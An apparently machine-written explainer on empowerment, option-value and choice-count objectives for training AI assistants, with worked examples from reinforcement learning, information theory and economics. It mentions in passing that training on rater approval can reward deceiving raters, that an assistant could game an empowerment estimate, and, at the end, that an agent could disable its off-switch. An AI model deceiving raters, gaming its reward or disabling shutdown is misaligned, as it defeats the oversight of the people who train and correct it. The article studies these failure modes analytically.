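# Empowerment and option-value objectives for AI assistants, and whether they can train language assistants

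## How can an assistant help someone without knowing what they want?

Empowerment and option-value objectives are rules for training an AI assistant to expand, or at least protect, what a person is able to do. The more familiar approach is for the assistant to work out what the person wants and then try to bring it about. Researchers developed these objectives mostly with simulated robots and video games, and in 2025 applied one to a language model that helps programmers. The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward, and from information theory, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another.

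### A blocked hallway

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who wants to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could push the objects aside so the person can walk through, or it could pick the person up and carry them to the far end. Du and colleagues don't call either option correct, since that depends on the context, but only the first lets the person act for themselves.

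In reinforcement learning, the *state* is whatever matters for what happens next, which here means where the person, the robot and each object are. An *action* is something the person or the robot can do in that state, such as taking a step or pushing a box. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward* is a number the robot receives after each time step. Training adjusts the robot's policy to increase its expected total reward, usually counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones.

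*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the same terms with a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of a target. The designer can write that reward down because the target is known, whereas nobody has told the robot in the hallway where the person is going.

### Working out the goal

The usual remedy is *goal inference*, in which the assistant watches what the person does, works out what they want, and acts to bring it about. Suppose the hallway leads to a kitchen on the left and a bedroom on the right, and the robot initially considers both destinations equally likely. Under its model of how people behave, someone going to the kitchen takes a first step to the left 90% of the time, and someone going to the bedroom does so 20% of the time. If the person steps left, the probability of "kitchen" rises by Bayes' rule to 0.9 / (0.9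 + 0.2), or 82%, and the robot starts clearing the left side.

In an *assistance game*, the user is a second player rather than someone the robot only studies. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a version in which the user and the robot both receive the user's reward. Only the user knows at the start what that reward depends on, so the user has a reason to teach the robot.

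In one of their examples, a user makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the user values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two paperclips. A robot that infers from this that she wants paperclips makes 90 more, for a total value of 47.84. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own turn, but the robot can infer that she values them almost equally. It then makes 50 of each, and the total is 51.

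For years such games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, where the number of possible goals exceeded 10^400. With its help, a simulated builder finished 80% of the house instead of 71%, and placed or broke 158 blocks instead of 200. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions. So this alternative to empowerment works, at least where the designers can describe the space of goals.

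*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a user and an assistant to each learn a near-optimal policy over repeated rounds. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies a robot that keeps a running belief over candidate goals, and points out that this belief depends on the user's whole policy as well as on the action the robot has just seen. For example, a step to the left gives the robot little information about the user's goal if the user would step left whatever the goal was.

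### Two ways to get the goal wrong

Goal inference fails, first, when the user's true goal is not among the goals the robot considers. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among those candidates, so the one that fits the user's behaviour least badly looks likely even when none fits well. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot's arm down to make it carry cups close to the table. None of the robot's candidate goals involves distance to the table, so it treats the push as evidence about something else.

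An assistant that is wrong or unsure about a person's goal can be worse than no assistant. In a simulation by Du and colleagues, such a robot sometimes moved a block on top of the goal. The simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new evidence about the goal, and the two stayed that way until time ran out.

Bobu and colleagues partly fix this problem by having the robot estimate how well any of its candidate goals explains what the person does, and discount the evidence when none does. They concede that this method can fail to detect the problem. The richer the list of candidates, the more likely a wrong one explains the person's behavior fairly well, and the robot then attributes the remaining mismatch to ordinary clumsiness rather than to a missing goal.

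The other failure is a wrong model of behaviour. In the earlier example, if boxes on the right made everyone step left first, the step would not be evidence of where the person was going. The odds of kitchen and bedroom would still be even, but the robot would be 82% sure of the kitchen. Most systems assume that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, with some random error. Behavioural economists have documented many systematic departures from this, such as giving too much weight to the near future.

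Researchers disagree about how much such errors matter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the behaviour model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a similar worst-case result, but their construction requires a user whose quirks affect exactly the actions the robot happened to observe. They also show that, under a smoothness condition, the expected error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Roughly, the condition is that once raising the value of an outcome has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again.

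Their experiments, some with data from real people, are consistent with the milder result. This is only partly reassuring, because the guarantee covers only the error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues note that in an unfamiliar environment, even a small error in the reward can have large effects once a machine acts on it.

A person may also have no settled goal for the assistant to find. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) observes that people sometimes do not know their goals and sometimes change them.

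### Widening what the user can reach

The alternative is to enable the user to reach more of the things they might want. Du and colleagues sketch a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that infers goals guesses B. A robot that tries to increase the number of different places the person can reach opens both B and C. It gains nothing by opening door A, which is too small for the person, or door D, which leads to the same place as C.

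People often value having an option before they know whether they will use it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people immediately say it is, even with no bottle to open and without imagining their whole life with and without one. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* compares the assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make choices that matter rather than prescribing the best outcome.

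An empowerment-based assistant needs no list of possible goals and no theory of how goals produce behaviour, but it does need to know which actions are the user's and what tends to follow from them. It also assumes that giving the user more influence serves their goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes empowerment methods as a special case of the assistance game, in which a measure of the user's influence is an easily computed proxy for the reward that only the user knows. If the user's goal is a state with few options, increasing their influence can lead away from it. Du and colleagues also found that inferring the goal worked better when the list of possible goals was short and correct.

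### Influence in bits

To train on "what the user can reach", somebody has to turn it into a number. Most of the measures start from *entropy*, the amount of uncertainty about an outcome before you see it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of outcome x and the sum runs over all outcomes. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely outcomes has 2. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time has 0.88, because you can often guess it, and a coin with two heads has none.

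Now suppose that somebody in the next room tosses a fair coin and calls out the result. If the caller is always right, the call removes all your uncertainty and has told you 1 bit. If the caller is wrong one time in ten, you still have the uncertainty of a coin weighted 90 to 10, which is 0.47 bits, so the call has told you 0.53. A caller who is right half the time has told you nothing. This quantity is the *mutual information* between the call and the coin. Salge and colleagues write it as

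I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y|X), the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about Y that remains on average once you know X.

The same calculation gives different values for the robot's two ways of helping in the hallway. Let X be the person's choice to head for the kitchen or the bedroom, each with probability one half, and let Y be where they end up. While the boxes block the way, the person stays put whatever they choose, so the mutual information is 0. If the robot clears a path, the person's choice determines where they end up, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the robot instead carries the person to the kitchen regardless of their choice, the mutual information is 0 again, even if they wanted to go there.

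A person who always chooses the kitchen also scores 0, even when the hallway is clear, because this score measures the influence that people's actions actually have. Empowerment in the strict sense measures the most influence their actions could have.

### How chat models learn from comparisons

A chat model starts out as a network that continues text. Lambert describes the standard method for turning it into an assistant, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train the network on example questions and answers, until it answers a question instead of adding more questions. Next they show people pairs of replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a preference model (usually called a reward model in the literature) on those choices to give any reply a score. If replies A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the model is trained so that 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A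 − r_B)) predicts the probability that a person prefers A. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when A's score is 2 higher.

Finally, the chat model writes replies, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Current systems also have other training stages, including one that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. But a program can't check the answers to much of what people ask a chat model.

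In the terms of the hallway example, the prompt is the state, the whole reply is a single action and the score is the reward. The standard set-up has no next state, because the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model has just written. A reply that leaves its reader confused or wrongly confident therefore lowers the model's score only if the people comparing replies would have marked it down on sight.

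People's ratings of replies may well not teach an assistant what they want. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that people can be fooled into approving of unhelpful replies, so training on their approval rewards deception, and that scoring one reply at a time discourages a model from asking what the user meant. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves that training on comparisons alone can leave a model well short of its best, even when the comparisons are unlimited and free of error.

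Ratings are also slow and expensive to collect. The method of Ellis and colleagues needs only text that people have already written, with no stated goal and nobody to judge the replies. That is a large part of the appeal of empowerment as a training signal. Removing raters means the assistant can't fool them, but it also means they can't object to its replies.

A robot that moves boxes in a hallway changes what a person can do there, but a language assistant acts mainly by changing what people believe. A belief can widen someone's choices, narrow them, or only make them feel wider. Can a measure of what a person is able to do, designed for physical settings, be used to train a language assistant?

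## How is empowerment defined and calculated?

Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and what follows, across all the ways they could choose their actions. It therefore counts a person's ability to walk to the bedroom even if they always walk to the kitchen.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, introduced empowerment for simulated organisms that had no task of their own. They noticed that nearby sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person, and they wanted one quantity that covered all three. Counting the available actions, much as Othello players do when they try to keep many legal moves open, can mislead because two actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions.

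Empowerment is based on *channel capacity*, a concept from communications engineering. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry, over all ways of using it. If we treat an agent's actions as a message it sends into the world, and its later perceptions as the message it receives back, then empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to later perceptions.

### The formula

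For a person in state s, empowerment is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S_T | s)

Here A is a sequence of T actions, and S_T is the state after the last of them. The rule p(a) assigns a probability to each possible sequence, and the maximum is over all such rules. The environment fixes the probability that each sequence leads to each final state. The result is in bits and lies between zero and the base-2 logarithm of the number of action sequences or the number of final states, whichever is smaller.

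When an assistant is present, its behaviour is part of the user's environment. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, write this as

p(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

where a is the user's action, b is the assistant's, π is the assistant's policy and the sum runs over everything the assistant might do. A change in π therefore changes the user's empowerment, which is what makes it possible to train an assistant on the measure.

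The original definition uses the agent's sensor readings at the end of the sequence, while later work often uses the state itself. This choice can greatly affect the result, as in Salge and colleagues' example of a simulated agent that can push a box around a grid. If the agent's sensors register only its own position, the box has no effect on its empowerment. If they also register the box's position, empowerment is higher near the box, even though the agent's abilities are the same. Anyone who applies the measure to a user also has to decide which features of the world make two outcomes different.

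### Doors and errors

Suppose a person stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room, and T is one step. If they are equally likely to pick each door, the entropy of the room they end up in is 2 bits. The door determines the room, so the mutual information between them is also 2 bits. Favoring some doors would make the room easier to guess and lower the mutual information, so 2 bits is the maximum, which is the person's empowerment.

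If two of the four doors lead to the same room, picking all four equally often gives that room a probability of one half, and the mutual information is 1.5 bits. The mutual information is highest when the three rooms are equally likely, which means taking each unshared door a third of the time and each of the other two a sixth of the time. The person's empowerment is this maximum, log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Closing one of the two doors to the shared room would not change it.

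In the last case there are two doors and two rooms, but each door leads to the wrong room 10% of the time. The calculation is the same as for the caller who gets one coin toss in ten wrong, and for the disk drive in MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* that flips one bit in ten. Mutual information is highest when the person chooses both doors equally often, which gives an empowerment of about 0.53 bits. The 10% error rate has removed almost half of the person's influence. If the doors always led to the wrong room, empowerment would return to 1 bit, because the person's choice would again determine where they ended up.

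Empowerment depends on how many distinct outcomes a person can reliably bring about, not on how many actions they have. When every action has exactly one outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of final states the person can reach. Noise can reduce it far below that. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 states in which a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, with the probabilities drawn at random. Perfect control over five outcomes would give 2.32 bits, but average empowerment was 0.585 bits.

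### How far ahead to look

The *horizon* T is the number of steps over which the person's actions can take effect. Salge and colleagues reproduce an early experiment in a 10-by-10 maze, where an agent can move in four directions or stay put. Over five steps it has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible action sequences. Depending on where it starts, it can reach between 11 and 46 squares, so its empowerment is between 3.46 and 5.52 bits. Empowerment is highest in squares close to many corridors.

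With a horizon of one step, only adjacent walls affect the score, so an agent in the middle of a tiny room can score as high as one in an open field. With a very long horizon, the agent can reach any of the 100 squares from any other, so every position has the same score, log₂ 100 or 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

The formula doesn't determine what the horizon T should be. A student who spends the evening revising has fewer options that night and perhaps many more in five years, so assistants with short and long horizons could give opposite advice.

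### Actions chosen in advance

The standard definition is *open-loop*, meaning that the person commits to the whole sequence of actions at the start and carries it out without looking at what happens on the way. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes these actions as selected "blindly". In a *closed-loop* version, each action can depend on everything the person has seen so far.

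A harbour with two piers illustrates the difference. One ferry goes to an island and the other to the mainland. When a passenger arrives, the harbour master assigns the ferries to piers at random, and a board shows which is which. The passenger first walks to the harbour, then boards at the left or right pier. If she must choose a pier before she sets out, either choice takes her to the island half the time, so her open-loop empowerment over the destination is 0. Her closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit, because she can read the board before choosing a pier and so reach either destination.

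Salge and colleagues left out feedback because it makes the calculation much harder, and they expected it to make little difference in most scenarios. That may be reasonable for an agent in a maze whose layout never changes. At the harbour, omitting feedback means the open-loop score is the same with or without the board.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a closed-loop form of empowerment that measures influence over the whole path as well as the final state. They point out that it is never smaller than the open-loop value.

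### Finding the maximum

In the door examples, symmetry shows which pattern of choice is best. Finding it usually requires a search, and the standard method is the *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm*, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto developed independently in 1972. The algorithm starts with every action sequence equally likely, then repeats a few steps.

1. Work out how likely each final state is overall, given the current probabilities of the actions: p(s′) = Σ p(a) p(s′ | a).
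2. Give each action a score for how much its outcomes stand out from that overall mixture: d(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [p(s′ | a) / p(s′)].
3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then divide all of them by their total so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Recalculate the scores. Their average, weighted by the new probabilities, is the current estimate of empowerment. Stop when it barely changes, and otherwise go back to step 3.

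In the example with four doors, two of which share a room, each unshared door leads to a room that is initially reached with probability 1/4, so its score is log₂ 4 = 2. Each of the other two doors leads to a room reached with probability 1/2, so its score is log₂ 2 = 1. Step 3 multiplies the probabilities of the unshared doors by 4 and those of the shared doors by 2. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which are already optimal. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) proves that one update is always enough when every action has exactly one outcome.

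Empowerment takes longer to calculate when the outcomes of actions are partly random. Suppose a person in a room can either wait or push a stiff door, which opens half the time. If it opens, they go through, and otherwise they stay where they are. The algorithm works as follows.

| Updates | Probability of pushing | d(wait) | d(push) | Estimated empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.311 |
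| 1 | 46% | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 44% | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 40% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.322 |

Pushing loses probability because its outcome is harder to tell apart from that of waiting. At the limit, both actions have the same score, and shifting more probability between them would not improve the estimate. The true value always lies between the current estimate and the largest score, so the remaining error is at most the difference between those two.

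The best pattern of actions in the formula is, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, a device for scoring the state, not a prediction of what the person will do. The pattern might include pushing the door 40% of the time, but someone who wanted to leave the room would push it every time until it opened.

### Large environments

Blahut–Arimoto needs the probability of every final state under every action sequence. Mohamed and Rezende say the computation it takes is proportional to N^T × S², where N is the number of actions, T the number of steps and S the number of states. For five actions, five steps and a grid of 20 by 20 squares, that is 3,125 × 400², or 500 million. Adding five more steps multiplies the computation by 3,125. Adding a movable box multiplies the number of states by about 400, and so the computation by about 160,000. If the state is a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels,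 there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, which makes the calculation infeasible.

One way around this is to sample. Salge and colleagues describe a method by Jung and colleagues that samples outcomes for each action and replaces the sum in step 2 with an average over the samples. The method still requires a model of the noise, because it uses the probability of each sampled outcome under every other action. It was also too slow to run on a robot while it was moving.

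Cruder sampling can badly overstate empowerment. If you try 1,000 actions once each and record the results finely enough, every action will appear to have a unique outcome. The estimate will then be log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, even if the outcomes are pure chance.

When positions and forces vary continuously and there is no noise, empowerment is infinite, because a single real number can carry unlimited information. Researchers therefore add noise and limit how forceful the actions can be. If the outcome is roughly a linear function of the actions plus bell-shaped noise, the problem splits into independent directions of influence. Each direction carries ½ log₂(1 + r) bits, where r is the strength of the action's effect relative to the noise, so r = 3 gives 1 bit and r = 15 gives 2.

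A procedure called water-filling then divides the limited force among the directions. It starts with the direction where force has the most effect and adds weaker ones when they become equally worthwhile. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses this approach. The calculation is fast, but the resulting empowerment value, in bits, depends on how much noise the designer chose to add.

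### Guessing the action from the outcome

Mohamed and Rezende found a way to estimate empowerment from experience alone, with no table of probabilities. They use the fact that mutual information is symmetric. Instead of measuring how well the actions predict the final state, you can measure how well the final state reveals the actions. They train a neural network, the *decoder*, to look at the first and last states and guess which actions came between them. If q is the probability that the decoder gives to the actions that really occurred, then

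I(A; S_T | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log₂ q

The right-hand side is a *variational lower bound*. It equals the mutual information if the decoder's probabilities are exactly right and is lower otherwise. In the example of the two doors that lead to the wrong room 10% of the time, a decoder that gives the left door a probability of 90% when the person is in the left room yields the true figure of 0.53 bits. One that gives it 70% yields 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.7 + 0.1 log₂ 0.3, or 0.36 bits. An overconfident decoder that gives it 99% yields 0.32 bits.

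A second network, the *source*, proposes action sequences, and training alternates between it and the decoder. The agent tries the proposed sequences and records where they lead, and the decoder learns to identify each sequence from its outcome. The source then shifts towards sequences that the decoder can identify, much as Blahut–Arimoto shifts towards actions with distinctive outcomes. Another network learns to output the resulting empowerment of a state directly, so after training, computing it takes a single pass through that network.

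Mohamed and Rezende checked the method against Blahut–Arimoto in mazes of at most 400 states. Their networks took only 20-by-20-pixel images as input. The two methods produced matching maps of high and low empowerment, and in a maze with two rooms the correlation with the exact values was 1.00. In environments too large for an exact calculation, the agent's behaviour was at least plausible. In one, empowerment was highest around a key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door it opened. In another, the agent built a wall to stop a flow of lava.

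These results show that the estimate can identify useful states in small worlds, but not how close it is to the true value in large ones. A state may get a low estimate because the person has little influence there, or because the decoder has not learnt to recognise their actions. An assistant trained on the estimate could increase its reward by keeping the user in states where the decoder works well. The contrastive methods of 2024 also learn from experience, but train a network to tell real pairings of action and outcome from mismatched ones.

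### What the score leaves out

Empowerment does not depend on whether the outcomes are good. An agent that can choose among four doors to four different rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, whether the rooms are pleasant or burning. Klyubin and colleagues accepted this from the beginning, remarking in their 2005 paper that an animal living in the dark would keep an ability to produce flashes it could see, whether or not the flashes were useful to it.

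Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which this leads an assistant to make a very bad choice. A user has three time steps, four possible goals, and a board of seven switches that don't affect any of the goals. The assistant can either let the user move to the goals, or block the goals and make the switches work. With the switches working, the user has eight choices at each step, counting doing nothing, which makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the goals open, the user can reach one of four goals at one of three times or stay put, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the switches and leave the user unable to reach any of their goals. It would make the same choice if only the final state counted, because the switches would then score 6 bits and the goals 2.32.

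The usual calculation also doesn't depend on whether people know what they can do. If the harbour master assigned the ferries before the passenger set out, the assignment is part of the starting state, and the formula gives her 1 bit even if she has never seen the board and doesn't know which pier to choose. A different version conditions only on what the agent knows. Salge and colleagues report that average empowerment calculated this way is never higher than when the full state is known, and never lower than when nothing about it is known. For the passenger, these limits are 1 bit and 0. Telling her which pier to go to therefore adds 1 bit to her score if the designer uses only what she knows, but nothing if the designer uses the full state.

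Finally, the score counts options that the person would never use. Klyubin and colleagues (2008) compare the calculation to removing whatever controls an agent's behaviour and studying the "empty shell" that remains. A user who would only ever go through one of the four doors still has 2 bits of empowerment, and an assistant that kept the other three clear would be rewarded as much as if the user used them. The 2024 methods instead train on *effective empowerment*, which measures the influence of the user's actual behaviour.

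## How do option value and counts of choices differ from empowerment?

Empowerment measures how much a person can influence, regardless of how much they value the outcomes. Economists began putting a value on open choices about thirty years before Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment, and they usually based that value on what the person might later want. Several measures from machine learning fall between these two approaches.

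### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers decisions such as whether to develop wild land. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how much people will value the land in its natural state. A planner who uses only the average estimate of that value will develop too readily, because preserving the land keeps the chance to decide later with better information. The extra value of keeping that chance is the *option value*. Economists also call it quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older concept that depends on people's dislike of risk.

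Suppose X is worth 6 for certain, while Y is worth either 10 or 0 with equal chance, and you will learn which tomorrow. If you commit today, you should take X, because Y is worth only 5 on average. If you wait, you will take Y half the time and get 10, and otherwise take X and get 6, for an average of 8. The option is therefore worth 2. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form, which for this case is

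option value = E[max(X, Y)] − max(E[X], E[Y])

where E is the average over everything you might learn. It can't be negative, since you are free to ignore what you learn. It is zero if you learn nothing before choosing, or if nothing you could learn would change your choice, as when X is worth 10. The empowerment of someone who can choose between X and Y is 1 bit in all of these cases.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that Arrow and Fisher's measure differs from the one Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investments, though Fisher had argued that the two were equivalent. Suppose that committing to X today brings a bonus of 3, so that it yields 9 in total, against 8 for waiting. Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait, so it is still 2. Dixit and Pindyck's is the difference between the best you can do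 when waiting is allowed and the best you can do when it isn't, so it falls to 0, because you would commit today either way. An assistant rewarded for Arrow and Fisher's measure might hold a decision open when the user would do better to commit now.

Good advice can reduce option value too. If an assistant finds out today what Y is worth and tells the user, the user can expect 8 from deciding today, so waiting adds nothing and the option value falls from 2 to 0. A designer who wants the assistant to share what it knows should therefore reward the expected worth of the user's best choice, which is 8, rather than the option value.

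### Not knowing what you will want

In the example, the uncertainty is about Y, but it could also be about your own tastes. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and one item from it later. Adding pasta to the menu doesn't help someone who knows they will order the fish, so a person who strictly prefers a menu with both to a menu with either dish alone seems to be allowing for a change of mind.

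Kreps proved that this way of choosing has a simple form if it meets two conditions. A menu must be at least as good as any part of it, and if adding certain items to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a longer version of that menu mustn't either. The person then ranks menus as if by

V(A) = Σ p(s) max u(x, s)

where s is a possible future taste, p(s) is its probability, u(x, s) is how much someone with that taste would value item x, and the maximum is over the items x on menu A. The earlier example has two equally likely tastes, one that values Y at 10 and one that values it at 0. The menu with both items is worth 8, X alone is worth 6 and Y alone is worth 5.

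An assistant can't recover the probabilities of someone's future tastes by watching them choose between menus. If you halve the probability of one taste and double the value of every option under that taste, the ranking of menus stays the same. A person who insists on having pasta available may think they will probably want it, or may think that unlikely but expect to want it badly if they do.

### Counting the options

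You could avoid tastes altogether and just count the items. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, prove that three plausible axioms leave no alternative. In terms of ways to get to work, they are:

1. Two menus with one item each give equal freedom. Having only the bus is as free as having only the train.
2. Two items give more freedom than one of them alone.
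3. Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

The first axiom implies that the bus alone ties with the train alone. The third axiom implies that they still tie when walking is added to both, so bus-or-walk ties with train-or-walk. Repeating this step shows that all menus of two items tie, then all menus of three, and so on. The second axiom implies that bus-or-walk beats the bus alone. Adding the train to both preserves that ranking, so three items beat two. Menus are therefore ranked only by their number of items, which Pattanaik and Xu themselves call a "naive principle".

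Counting options gives full weight to near-identical ones. A menu with only a red bus ties with a menu with only a train. If you add a blue bus to both, the third axiom implies that two buses give as much freedom as a bus and a train. Ryan (2012) surveys two repairs in *Freedom of Opportunity*. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed sorting the options into groups of similar ones and counting the groups. Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert treats options as points in space, so an option adds to the range of choice only if it lies outside the region the others span. If the options differ only in price, one priced between two others adds nothing.

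Both repairs, like empowerment, require someone to specify which differences matter. If the state description includes the colour of the bus you arrived on, arriving on a red bus and arriving on a blue bus are two distinct outcomes.

The economist Amartya Sen criticized the first axiom, which treats all single-option menus as equally free. He thought it absurd to say that someone who may only hop home on one leg is as free as someone who may only walk. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested that an added option should count only if some reasonable person would prefer it to everything already on the menu. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, show why this can't be combined with the first axiom. Suppose every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Then having both options gives more freedom than hopping alone but only as much as walking alone, so the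 two single-option menus can't tie. To discount worthless options, a measure needs some information about what people want.

### Training an agent to give others more choice

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper to increase the choices of another software agent, which they call the leader. They define three measures:

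- Discrete choice is the number of different states the leader might be in after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of that state, H(S_{t+n} | s_t), given how the leader usually behaves.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, H(A_t | s_t).

Entropic choice is mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y|X), without the second term. If every action has only one outcome, that term is zero, and entropic choice equals the influence of the leader's actual behaviour. Otherwise, entropic choice also includes randomness that the leader doesn't control. For example, someone whose four doors each lead to one of four rooms at random has 2 bits of entropic choice but no empowerment. Franzmeyer and colleagues also condition on the helper's actions, so that the helper can't raise the score just by behaving erratically, but this doesn't remove randomness from other sources.

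The helper can learn the measure by watching where the leader goes, without a simulator or a list of the leader's actions. Immediate choice takes the least computation, but a helper could increase its reward by making a decided leader hesitate. A leader who goes left 90% of the time has 0.47 bits of immediate choice, while one who goes left half the time has 1 bit.

Franzmeyer and colleagues first tried the method on small grids. In one, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper learned to stand on the switch when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. In another grid, the apple was in a dead end. A helper that looked only one step ahead, but gave later steps a lot of weight, stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because a dead end offers few choices. Helpers with longer horizons stayed out of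 the way. A helper using Du and colleagues' empowerment method opened the door with horizons of two to five steps and left the dead end clear with horizons of one or two, so only a horizon of two worked in both grids.

The larger tests used immediate choice. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to eat it. With a cooperative partner, the leader collected 94.3% of the possible reward, and its immediate choice was 55.3% of the maximum. With a partner that moved at random, these figures fell to 4.0% and 19.1%. A helper trained to raise the leader's immediate choice was about as useful as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, helpers trained to raise immediate choice protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers that shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this was because the leader's choice changes at every step,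 whereas the shared reward arrived mainly when a pursuer caught the leader.

They also tried a task with no movement, in which a helper divided three kinds of resource between two consumers who each wanted only two of them. About 34% of attempts to consume something failed when the helper shared resources at random, compared with 7% to 8% when it used the choice measures and 8% when it knew what the consumers wanted.

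These are good results for a signal with no information about goals. But in foraging and tag, the researchers calculated the reward directly from the leader's policy, so those tests don't show that a helper could estimate it by observing the leader. The leaders were also trained programs that tended to have more choice when they were doing well, whereas a person who has found what they were looking for may have very little left to choose.

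### Protecting what is still possible

Other researchers wanted to stop AI systems from causing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of a state as 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and something in between if getting there takes time or luck. *Relative reachability* compares the current state with a baseline and averages the losses:

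penalty = average over all states y of max(R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0)

An agent that breaks a hundred vases loses access to more states than one that breaks a single vase, so its penalty is larger. A simpler rule, which only checks whether the agent can still return to the baseline, gives both agents the maximum penalty.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once somebody eats it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing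 nothing at that one step. An assistant that protects a user's options needs a similar rule, or it may try to prevent the user from making any permanent choice.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their *attainable utility preservation* gives the agent a set of extra reward functions and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them:

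penalty(a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

Here Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under goal i if it took action a now. The designer scales this penalty and subtracts it from the reward for the main task. In tests on small grids, five random extra goals were enough to prevent side effects, even though they contained no information about what to avoid, apparently because the ability to pursue one goal depends on much the same things as the ability to pursue another. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to other scoring functions and adjusts the size of the penalty during use.

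The penalty covers gains as well as losses. Otherwise, an agent that expected someone to switch it off could disable the switch without penalty, since staying on only increases what it can attain. Penalizing gains makes sense for an agent's own abilities, but if a designer measured the user's abilities in the same way, the assistant would lose reward for unlocking a door for the user.

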